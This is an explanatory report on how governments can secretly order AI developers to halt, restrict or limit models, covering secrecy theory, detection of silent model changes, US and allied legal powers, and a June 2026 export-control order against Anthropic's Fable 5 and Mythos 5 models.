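# Accountability for Secret Government Orders to AI Developers During a Crisis

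## What a secret order to an AI developer is

A secret order to an AI developer is a binding government instruction to a company that builds AI models, where officials keep the order's existence, content or reasons from the public. The main companies in question are the frontier developers, the few firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They mostly run their models on servers they control, and customers use the models over the internet. An official can therefore change what millions of people can do with such a model by ordering a single company to act, and the change can take effect the same day.

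Governments have sent secret orders to telephone and internet companies for decades, mostly to obtain customers' data. Those orders don't change the service itself, but an emergency order to an AI developer usually would, so it may affect customers who never learn that it exists.

### Halts, access restrictions and capability limits

A halt stops a model from running. For example, officials might learn that a new model will write working attacks on power stations and tell the company to switch it off that night. An access restriction keeps the model running but bars some people from using it, as when the US government told Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. A capability limit removes one ability but leaves the model available to its users. Officials might tell a company to make its model refuse to look for flaws in one widely used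 encryption library, which is software that scrambles data for banks and messaging apps. A capability limit can also forbid a company to develop an ability that its models do not yet have, which in practice means stopping a research project.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July 2026, covers all three kinds of order. Large developers would have to keep the technical means to shut a model down and to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use, and regulators would have to consider milder steps such as "disabling or restricting a capability". In practice, an order of one kind can have the effect of another. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could ensure compliance with the June order only by disabling both models for every customer,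 so an access restriction became a halt.

An order is backed by law and carries a penalty for disobedience, whereas an informal request has no stated legal force. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the US administration made such a request in 2026, when it asked several developers to pause research that could help break encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, has disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

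A company can in principle turn down a request, but it may not feel able to, since the same government may buy its products, control its exports and follow up with an order. Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at a British defence think tank, wrote in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the state can also command what a company offers voluntarily. Requests are in one respect harder to police than orders, because an order leaves a document, a signature and a legal basis that somebody can challenge, while a request may leave only the memory of a phone call.

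### The parts of secrecy

Officials who want secrecy must decide separately whether to reveal at least five things: the order's existence, its recipient, its requirements, the reasons for it and its duration. Recent American orders have differed considerably in which of these were disclosed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced the June order on the day it arrived and described what it required, and that a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. But Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern behind the order.

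In other cases, officials keep the recipients secret. The NSA has an acknowledged role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models, but *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part. Officials can also admit that rules exist but withhold their contents. The White House confirmed that it had talked to OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for judging the cybersecurity risks of new models, but Semafor reported in August 2026 that the White House did not plan to publish the details.

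An order's duration gets the least attention, though it matters a good deal to anyone who depends on a model. A hospital can wait if it knows a restriction will end in thirty days, but otherwise it has to start moving its software elsewhere. There is rarely a strong security reason to hide an end date, although an attacker might infer from it how long a flaw will take to fix.

The parts are not fully independent, because disclosing one can reveal another. If the government published the invented order about the encryption library, the content would reveal the reason, and attackers would quickly start examining that library. An order to switch the model off would reveal far less. A government can therefore usually be more open about a halt than about a capability limit. This is awkward, because outsiders can detect a halt themselves and have the most trouble detecting a capability limit.

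### Deep and shallow secrets

*Deep Secrecy*, by the legal scholar David Pozen (2010), provides terms for such differences, building on a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988 for private dealings. A closed meeting about an employee's work is a shallow secret if she knows that it happened but not what her boss said there, and a deep secret if she has no idea that it took place. Pozen defines a government secret as deep when a small group of similarly placed officials hides its existence from the public and from other officials, so that nobody outside the group can learn about the matter, check it or influence it. A government secret is shallow when ordinary citizens understand that officials are withholding something relevant and can make some estimate of what it is.

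Most real secrets fall somewhere in between, and Pozen places them by asking how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how early they know it. The running example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. While only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know, the secret is very deep. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers hear that something like it is being planned, the secret becomes shallower, not only because more people know but also because lawyers have a different job and may object. Telling the public just after the killing hardly helps, because it is too late to influence the decision.

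By these measures, an order to an AI developer cannot be quite as deep a secret as a plot inside one agency. Somebody at the company has to carry it out, and that person doesn't work for the government and probably has other loyalties. Pozen makes a similar point about so-called secret laws, which officials must at least show to the people who enforce them. This offers little protection, though, if the government tells three executives and adds a gag order, a legal ban on revealing that the order exists or what it requires.

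How deep a secret is also depends on how it is described. The public knows that governments worry about AI and code-breaking, so a secret described in those general terms is not deep. It becomes deep when the description is specific, because hardly anybody would guess that a particular model had stopped examining a particular library on official instructions. Pozen calls this the problem of specification and offers no formula for it, only the test of whether the public already knew enough to have meaningful notice of the secret.

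The depth of a secret matters because many checks on government start only when somebody asks. A request under the US Freedom of Information Act has to describe the records it seeks, and a lawsuit needs a plaintiff who knows enough to bring one. People can do neither if they don't know there is anything to ask about. Pozen therefore puts more hope in what he calls second-order disclosure, in which officials report that they have taken a certain type of action, for what kind of reason and under what authority, but keep the details secret.

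That would turn deep secrets into shallow ones, which would help but not solve the problem. Jenny-Brooke Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, has since drawn attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal or possibly illegal conduct. People who know that the government has cut off a model but can't find out why can complain, but they can't judge whether the decision was justified.

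### What outsiders can see

Users notice a halt within minutes because their requests fail, as does every product that other firms have built on the model. But they may not learn the cause. A company under a gag order could let its customers believe for a day or two that the fault is technical. Pozen counts this kind of active deception as a mark of deeper secrecy.

Whether people notice an access restriction depends on who loses access. A ban on all foreigners makes the news, but a ban on a dozen accounts looks like ordinary enforcement of a company's terms of service, and the account holders may mistake it for that. If officials restrict who may see a model before its release, nobody loses access they already had, so there is no change to notice.

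Capability limits are harder still, as a June 2026 case shows. Without any government order, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a hidden limit on requests about building advanced language models, such as the design of training systems. The model still answered, but Anthropic had added measures to make those answers less useful and did not tell users. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The same model's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology were visible to users, who were sent to a weaker model and shown a message.

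People learned of the hidden limit because Anthropic had described it in the model's system card, a 319-page safety report, and a reader found the passage (Willison, 2026). After an outcry, the company made the limit visible. The model had been out for only about a day, so the episode is weak evidence of whether users would have found the limit by testing. It does suggest that discovery depended heavily on the company's own disclosure, which a gag order would forbid.

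Companies can change a model's behaviour unannounced by altering a filter, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, or the routing of requests between models. These changes leave the model's name and its weights (the numbers that training produces) the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Eight keep public release notes, but only two flag safety-relevant changes. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the system answering their requests is the one that the company's safety report describes. Six have terms of service that restrict or could discourage independent benchmarking.

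Statistical tests offer users some help in detecting changes to a model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents this as a hypothesis test for a customer who can only send prompts and read answers. The null hypothesis is that the model's parameters are the same at two dates, and the alternative is that they differ. A good test seldom raises a false alarm, seldom misses a real change, and costs little enough to run all the time.

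*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detects changes to a language model using a finer signal than the text of its answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. Some services give customers the logarithms of these probabilities. The figures vary between runs even when nobody has changed the model, so the method uses simple statistics to separate real changes from noise. In laboratory trials, queries that sent one token and received one token back were enough to detect changes that existing monitoring missed.

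A carefully designed capability limit could probably evade both methods. If a filter acts only on questions about one encryption library, tests on any other topic will show no change. Testers also need earlier outputs for comparison, and they have none if the order arrives before the model's release. Even when they detect a change, an order may not be the cause, because new chips, different compiler settings or misdirected requests can also change a model's output.

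When a company stops a research project, there is no product to test. Only some employees and officials know of the order until one of them talks. By VandeHei's account, the cryptography request stayed secret for months.

### Arguments for and against secrecy

Secrecy is most justified when disclosure would give someone a weapon. A flaw in software or encryption stays dangerous until people replace what is broken, which can take years, and once published it cannot be made secret again. If officials explain that they halted a model because a certain trick makes it write attacks, they also teach people the trick. VandeHei reported a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the laboratories' work on encryption. Even without a theft, a rival that learned a line of research had succeeded would know where to spend money. Pozen accepts that some policies fail once outsiders know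 about them, even in general terms.

A critic can reply that this argument justifies secrecy only about the details of a flaw, and only while the flaw is open. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic themselves announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and the White House amplified the statement, so that much could be said in public. A supporter of secrecy can answer that the NSA had by then issued a warning and guidance on upgrading, and that the same announcement some months earlier would have given attackers a head start. That seems right, and it means the dispute is mainly about timing. The case for silence until defenders have had a chance to act is much stronger than the case for silence with no end date.

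Preventing panic is a weaker reason for secrecy. Pozen imagines health officials who discover a new virus, do not yet know how it spreads, and say nothing for a while to avoid needless fear. Even if the virus turns out to be mild and their silence looks wise, they have decided for everyone else that calm was worth more than the chance to take precautions. Officials could also give this reason for withholding almost any bad news.

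The Semafor column on the White House framework offered a more mundane defence of some secrecy. It argued that there was not much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. It also said the review was mainly useful for giving the government an early look at new cyber capabilities, which the government would want to keep private anyway. The column did accept the critics' comparison with other regulators, who do not approve medicines or test cars by secret methods.

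The strongest argument against secrecy is that it makes mistakes more likely. Officials who hide a decision lose the advice of people who might have told them it was wrong, and a closed group tends to confirm its own assumptions. Anthropic argued that the June order rested on a misunderstanding, since other public models could find the same minor software flaws that had apparently alarmed the government. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but outside experts could weigh the claim only because Anthropic could make it publicly.

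Officials may reply that they have classified evidence that the company lacks, and that they can reverse a mistaken halt but not a successful attack. This argument is persuasive for the first hours or days. It becomes less persuasive as the order continues, because the harm to users grows and officials have had time to show their evidence to someone.

Secrecy also makes it easier for a government to favour some companies over others. Hurel objected that a US executive order of June 2026 gives the government early access to models above a classified threshold, while "trusted partner" status can be very valuable to a company commercially. Access to officials may matter as much as evidence. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reported that Amazon raised the concerns behind the June order with the Treasury Secretary, and described the channels as improvised.

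A government could also use an order to punish a critic. Anthropic was already in dispute with the Department of Defense over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government had designated it a "supply chain risk". These facts don't show that the June order was retaliation. A company at odds with the government can also have a dangerous product, and it will complain about any order it gets. But outsiders can't confirm or dismiss the suspicion without knowing the government's reasons, which hurts even an honest government. An independent reviewer should therefore see those reasons, even if the public cannot.

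The last harm is to trust abroad. Hurel warned that customers in allied countries, having seen that they can lose a model overnight, will turn to home-grown systems or to Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. This is limited evidence about the effects of secrecy, because the June order was public from the first evening and foreign customers were alarmed by the abrupt loss of access. A fully hidden order would have avoided that alarm for a while. But Pozen argues that deep secrets, though they do no direct damage to trust while they last, provoke more outrage when they come out because nobody had any warning.

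Taken together, the arguments support withholding particular facts for a limited time but give little support to hiding an order from everyone outside the group that issued it. As a rule of thumb for hard cases, Pozen suggests that hiding a policy's existence is less objectionable when officials have clear legal authority, there is a crisis, the aims are narrow and uncontroversial, disclosure would do great harm, and the officials own up afterwards as fully, broadly and quickly as they can. An emergency order to an AI developer will often meet the conditions about crisis and harm, but it is doubtful that it will meet those about legal authority and owning up. When the public cannot know in advance, Pozen would have officials tell Congress, or if that isn't possible, other agencies, or as a last resort, other people within their own agency.

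### Four questions about any order

Holding a government to account for a secret order means asking who knew about it, who could object, who can check it later, and what happens if it was wrong. The hypothetical order about the encryption library shows what answering each question requires.

The number of people who knew about a secret order matters, but the variety of their backgrounds matters more. Twenty officials from one agency add less accountability than one cryptographer, one lawyer from another department and one member of Congress. It also matters what they knew, since a legislator who hears only that "a measure concerning encryption" is in force has learned very little.

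To object to a secret order, someone must know about it, have standing to challenge it and have time to do so. The company knows about the order and probably has standing, but it cannot be relied on to defend everyone else's interests. It may want government contracts, or may not mind losing a feature that few customers use. The banks that rely on the library would have wanted the model to keep finding flaws in it, but they do not know about the order.

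A secret order can be reviewed later only if someone recorded what officials believed at the time, what evidence they had, and what they told the company to do. Some date or event must also trigger the review, because a hidden order with no end date gives nobody a reason to look. Informal requests are the hardest to review because there may be no record of them.

The easiest question to leave out is what happens if the order was wrong. Officials could lift the order, tell affected users, compensate the company, correct the rule that allowed the mistake, or discipline whoever misstated the evidence. If none of these can happen, a reviewer who finds five years later that the library had no special weakness can only add a note to the file, and the model will keep refusing to examine the library.

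## Legal powers that can carry a secret order

No US statute gives the government a general power to halt an AI model or change what it can do. Officials who want to do so must adapt a law Congress wrote for something else, such as exports, wartime production or patents. The law they choose affects accountability because it determines who must sign the order and whether the company may talk about it.

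*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveys the laws that might support a licensing system for frontier models and concludes that a complete system would almost certainly need new legislation. An emergency order to one company needs much less legal authority. For example, in June 2026 a single letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

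### The is-informed letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and know-how that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. These rely mostly on a public list of more than 3,000 items, which companies can check to see whether a product needs a licence for a given country. The bureau can also privately notify a single company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export, even if the published rules require none.

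The process begins when officials decide that an export poses an unacceptable risk of being put to a use named in the rules, such as missiles, chemical weapons or the work of certain countries' military intelligence services. The president doesn't have to declare an emergency. A senior official of the bureau normally signs the letter, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the one in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That letter also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

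The requirement applies immediately. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the bureau avoids the usual procedure of publishing a draft rule and taking public comments. The company must then stop the exports or apply for a licence, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but they do not have to approve the letter that imposes the licence requirement. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, confirmed this to a House committee in July 2026 (S&P Global, 2026). A letter can therefore go out before officials in any other department have had a chance to object, which makes it more secret than an ordinary licensing decision.

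The rules set no end date for a letter, so it lasts until the bureau changes it, withdraws it or replaces it with a general rule. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis of the letter that eased the June controls, found no criteria for reimposing them and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary court review of agency action.

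Before 2026 the bureau had used these letters mainly for computer chips. On August 26, 2022 it told Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, that certain chips now needed a licence for export to China and Russia because of a risk of military use. Six weeks later it published general restrictions on AI chips for China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, private letters often come before broader public rules. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the bureau sent Nvidia further letters in 2025.

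The government does not publish these letters, but export law does not generally prohibit recipients from disclosing them. Nvidia disclosed its 2022 letter to investors within five days, and Anthropic announced the June letter on the evening it arrived. A company can usually keep a letter secret if it wants to, at least if the letter doesn't matter much to its investors.

### Who counts as a foreign recipient

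An export letter can apply to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule, which treats any release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a company shows controlled source code to a Brazilian engineer in its Seattle office, that counts as an export to Brazil. Lawful permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons.

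How much of an AI company's business this covers depends on what counts as a release. Rozenshtein argues that model weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect the company's own foreign staff. It could deny access to some of the researchers needed to fix whatever had worried the government.

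It is more doubtful that a letter can extend to customers. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of software as not being an export. Lawyers dispute whether the June letter fitted the law. The rules also generally exempt anything already published without restrictions, so they don't cover most open-weight models.

A narrower letter might be based on a model's output. Just Security has argued elsewhere that today's models can probably produce technical information that export rules already control, and that a user abroad could try to extract missile-guidance code without access to the weights. A company that received such a letter might comply by blocking those answers, for all users if it could not tell them apart, so the export rule would in effect limit the model's capabilities.

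Export law gives the government no direct way to stop an American company from training a model at home with American staff. But a letter barring foreign nationals from accessing the weights could still disrupt a training run, because it might suddenly remove much of the team. A separate rule requires Americans to get a licence before "supporting" certain foreign weapons or military-intelligence work. Bullock and colleagues note that the bureau can send letters under that rule too, but the rule applies only where there is a link to one of the prohibited uses.

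The 2018 act requires an annual report to Congress on how the controls are working, but not a report on each letter. In August 2025 Congress also required a yearly report on licence applications involving blacklisted companies in countries under US arms embargoes. Neither requirement would have made the department tell Congress when it sent a letter like the one to Anthropic.

### The Defense Production Act

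Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Title I, its most coercive part, lets the government put its own contracts ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities. The president has delegated these powers to several departments, with Commerce responsible for most of industry. A wilful violation carries a fine and up to a year in prison.

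The president need only deem the step "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). To control the general distribution of a material in the marketplace, the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Advanced chips might meet that test during a shortage. A finished model seems unlikely to, because serving another customer does not use it up.

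Bullock and colleagues describe two ways in which Title I could restrain AI development. The government could allocate chips only to companies that meet its safety conditions, or it could order a company to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. They call using Title I this way "unprecedentedly aggressive". No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and in the COVID-19 pandemic officials used the priority power to get more masks and ventilators made. The government could act less conspicuously by placing a priority order for most of a developer's computing time. The company would then have little left for training, and outsiders would see only a large government contract.

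Title VII of the act gives the government broad powers to demand information. In October 2023 President Biden used them to make developers report on their training runs, security and safety test results. Officials said they had started to collect reports by late January 2024. When Bullock and colleagues wrote that July, Commerce had published no rule or further details, so the public knew that the demand existed but very little about what it required. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

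The act has no general rule against companies disclosing the orders they receive, though the government can classify the terms of a particular contract. Its confidentiality rule restricts officials from publishing business information that companies give them. An interagency committee reports to Congress on the use of Title I. The act also shields a company from damages for obeying an order, which would make it harder for customers to sue over a sudden loss of service.

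Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress later extended them to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*), and a stopgap funding law then moved the date to December 11 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). That law was signed in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

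During a lapse in the Defense Production Act, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, but Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* suggests that they can arguably still place orders under existing ones. A few of the act's provisions never lapse, including the power to review and block foreign investments. Another permanent provision lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and protect the companies from antitrust suits. Bullock and colleagues suggest that developers could use such an agreement to pause training together. A House bill would limit the priority power to declared emergencies and disasters.

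### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis of most US sanctions. The president can use it after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat, wholly or largely from abroad, to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The president can then "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Treasury Department's sanctions office usually administers these controls.

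For an AI developer, that could mean a ban on serving customers in certain countries or a requirement to pass a safety test before selling subscriptions overseas. The act would not obviously apply to an American company that trains a model at home with its own money. It also excludes "informational materials", an exception Congress included to protect the exchange of books, films and news. No court has settled whether this exception covers a model's weights or its answers.

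The procedure is more public than the one for export controls. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president must publish the declaration in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and name the powers he intends to use. The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it. IEEPA also requires him to report to Congress immediately and at least every six months after that.

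These duties have not made emergencies rare. Andrew Boyle of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group in New York, found in 2021 that presidents had relied wholly or mainly on IEEPA in 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the 1976 act (cited by Bullock and colleagues). A declaration can be so general that the public learns of an emergency about foreign cyberattacks but not of an instruction to one firm. According to the Harvard Law Review, though, the sanctions office has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

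In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The justices showed that they will enforce limits on the act, but they left intact the power to block dealings with foreigners, which is the power that matters for access to a model.

The president could in theory use another emergency statute, Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, to shut down computers. After proclaiming a war or national emergency, the president may close or take over radio stations, as well as devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, operate between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz, and are suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles.

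Congress had in mind transmitters that might guide enemy bombers, but the definition, read literally, may cover many modern computers. Bullock and colleagues consider whether it could extend to data centres. They note that servers connected by optical fibre may fall outside it, and they think the power is unlikely to be used for AI. If a court accepted the broad reading, the president could halt training as well as release.

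### Presidential emergency action documents

Since the Eisenhower administration, officials have kept a set of drafts for the president to sign quickly in a catastrophe. These presidential emergency action documents include executive orders, proclamations and messages to Congress. They create no legal power, so each must rest on a statute or on the president's claimed constitutional authority. No administration has published one, and no statute requires the White House to show them to Congress.

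Outsiders know about presidential emergency action documents (orders drafted in advance for a president to sign in a crisis) mainly from budget papers and archives. Cold War records describe drafts on detaining people considered dangerous and censoring news. Records the Brennan Center obtained from the George W. Bush presidential library indicate that at least one draft under review in the 2000s concerned the emergency powers in the Communications Act.

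It is unknown whether any current draft concerns AI, though AI would be a natural subject for emergency planners. A signed order that relied on a declared emergency would still have to meet the publication rules of the National Emergencies Act. If the president relied on constitutional authority alone, those rules might not apply, and the public would then depend on someone inside the government to reveal the order.

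### Invention secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is the American power that most clearly silences a private recipient. It works through the patent system, because an inventor who wants a patent must describe the invention well enough for another specialist to make it. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, sets out the procedure:

1. Staff at the Patent Office screen each application against a list of sensitive subjects. The current list is classified. A version from 1971 included chemical weapons, but also solar generators and inflatable boats.
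2. If an application matches, the office sends it to a defence or other agency with expertise in the subject.
3. If the agency finds that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office issues a secrecy order and withholds the patent.
4. The inventor, and anyone else who knows about the invention, must then keep it secret. Those who don't may face a fine or prison, and the inventor can lose the patent.
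5. In peacetime the government must renew the order every year or let it end.

The inventor can ask the office to rescind the order and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but may have to argue without knowing why officials chose the application. The act also provides for compensation, but a congressional committee concluded in 1980 that this right was "more illusory than real". Nestor finds that few inventors challenge their orders in court.

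At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 invention secrecy orders were in effect, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The government imposed 356 new orders that year, compared with 45 in fiscal 2020. From fiscal 2020 through 2024, it imposed 674 and rescinded 81. Every order comes up for renewal each year, but most seem to be renewed routinely.

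Few of the new orders apply to people with no government connection. The office imposed 76 of these "John Doe" orders in those five years, and none in fiscal 2024. The Navy and Air Force together accounted for 281 of that year's 356 orders, and the NSA for two.

An AI developer could receive a secrecy order if it tried to patent a new way to break encryption. In 1978, the patent office put such an order on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and lifted it after public protest. A secrecy order would stop a developer from publishing the method, but not from running or training a model. A developer can also avoid these orders by not applying for a patent, and many prefer to keep their methods as trade secrets anyway.

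### Supply-chain exclusion

Two laws allow the government to exclude a supplier from government systems. Under 10 U.S.C. 3252, the Secretary of Defense or the head of a military service can exclude a company from contracts for national security systems, or tell contractors to exclude it as a subcontractor. This power applies when there is a risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert the system. The official must have a joint recommendation from senior procurement and technology officials and determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

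The official can also withhold the reasons, after finding that disclosing them would pose a greater risk to national security than withholding them. The excluded company then loses its right to contest the decision through a bid protest, the usual way to challenge a federal contract award. Committees of Congress must receive notice.

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the rest of the government as well. An interagency council recommends that agencies exclude a supplier or remove its products, and the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence can then issue the order. The company normally gets 30 days to respond to the council's initial notice, which stays confidential until an order is issued. The company can challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

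Neither law compels a developer to change a model or stop selling it to the public. But losing government business can badly hurt a company, so the threat of exclusion gives force to informal requests. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026. A commentator in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* reported that a federal judge had found likely illegal retaliation, apparently over this designation. Rozenshtein wrote in June that the company was still fighting the matter in court.

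### How the powers compare

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What it could reach | Secrecy | Required reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Risk of a named weapons or military use | Commerce Department | Foreign access and foreign staff; training only indirectly | Unpublished, but no general gag | Annual report on export controls, not on each letter |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | President deems it necessary for national defence | President or a delegated department | Contracts and computing resources; a halt to training only on an untested reading | No general gag; contract terms may be classified | Committee report to Congress on Title I |
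| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | President, usually through the Treasury | Foreign access and other foreign dealings | Declaration public; no general gag | Immediate report to Congress, then every six months |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Proclaimed war or national emergency | President | Possibly data centres, and so both training and release | Proclamation public; no general gag | Reports under the National Emergencies Act |
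| Presidential emergency action documents | Depends on the law behind each draft | President | Unknown | Drafts classified | None for the drafts |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Patent application and an agency's finding of harm | Patent Office, at an agency's request | Publication of an invention, not use of a model | Gag with criminal penalties | None in the act |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Risk of sabotage or subversion | Defense, Homeland Security or intelligence leaders | Use by government and its contractors | Reasons can be withheld; some notices confidential at first | Notice to committees of Congress |

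The invention secrecy order has the strictest gag but cannot stop a model, and the powers that might stop one leave the company largely free to disclose the order. To halt a model secretly, officials would probably have to rely on the company's cooperation or on the classification system. They could classify the order and show it only to employees with security clearances, who would risk prosecution by revealing it. Frontier developers that work for the military or the intelligence agencies already employ people with clearances.

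### British and Australian notices

Britain and Australia have legal powers to give a technology company an order and require it to keep the order secret. Both countries designed these powers mainly to help police and intelligence agencies obtain communications, so they are only loosely suited to halting an AI model.

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the means to help with surveillance warrants. A national security notice is broader and can require any steps the minister considers necessary for national security, including dealing with an emergency. A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve either kind of notice, and the company may not reveal that the notice exists without the minister's permission. The Act defines operators broadly,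 but no public ruling has settled whether the definition covers a company that offers an AI model over the internet.

Australia's equivalent, passed in 2018, covers almost any company that provides an electronic service to users in the country. The head of an intelligence or police agency can demand help that the company is already able to give. Only the Attorney-General, with the Communications Minister's agreement, can issue a notice requiring the company to build something new. No judge has to approve that notice, but the company can ask for a technical expert and a former judge to assess it. The law bars any notice from forcing a company to build a systemic weakness into its product.

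Unauthorised disclosure of an Australian notice can bring five years in prison. But the law allows a company to publish how many notices it received over a period of at least six months, and the government must publish annual totals for the notices used in criminal investigations.

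## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government used export controls for the first time to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use, as Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The controls lasted 18 days. Both sides have described parts of the episode on the record, but much of the detail comes from unnamed sources who have a stake in how it is portrayed.

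### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

A week earlier President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that the order ruled out mandatory licensing. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned launch several times and that nobody objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

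On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model does something its safeguards should block. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable on its own initiative. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

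Officials spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called again at 1 pm Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details. A source familiar with Anthropic also told Nolan that the deadline was 90 minutes. The two sources may be the same person, and Anthropic's public statement that night did not mention the call.

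If the timing is right, the deadline passed at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm. The company's refusal lasted for that afternoon, when it was refusing an informal request, not disobeying an order.

The letter required a licence for foreign access and on paper did not restrict American customers, but it was apparently meant to cut them off too. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke that evening with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said the company could not keep the model available under those terms. "That's the point," Lutnick replied, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. The Journal also reported that President Trump had approved the decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity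 weaknesses*.

Users lost access to Fable by about 10 pm. Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

### What the letter contained

For the first few days, outsiders could not read the order. Just Security noted at the time that the government had not published the order, the reason for it, or its legal basis. Reuters saw a copy on June 15, and Bloomberg published the letter the next day.

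Lutnick told Amodei that "until further notice" Anthropic needed an individual licence before any export, re-export or domestic transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He explained how to apply and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times.

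The letter rested on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown identifies:

- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the export bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.

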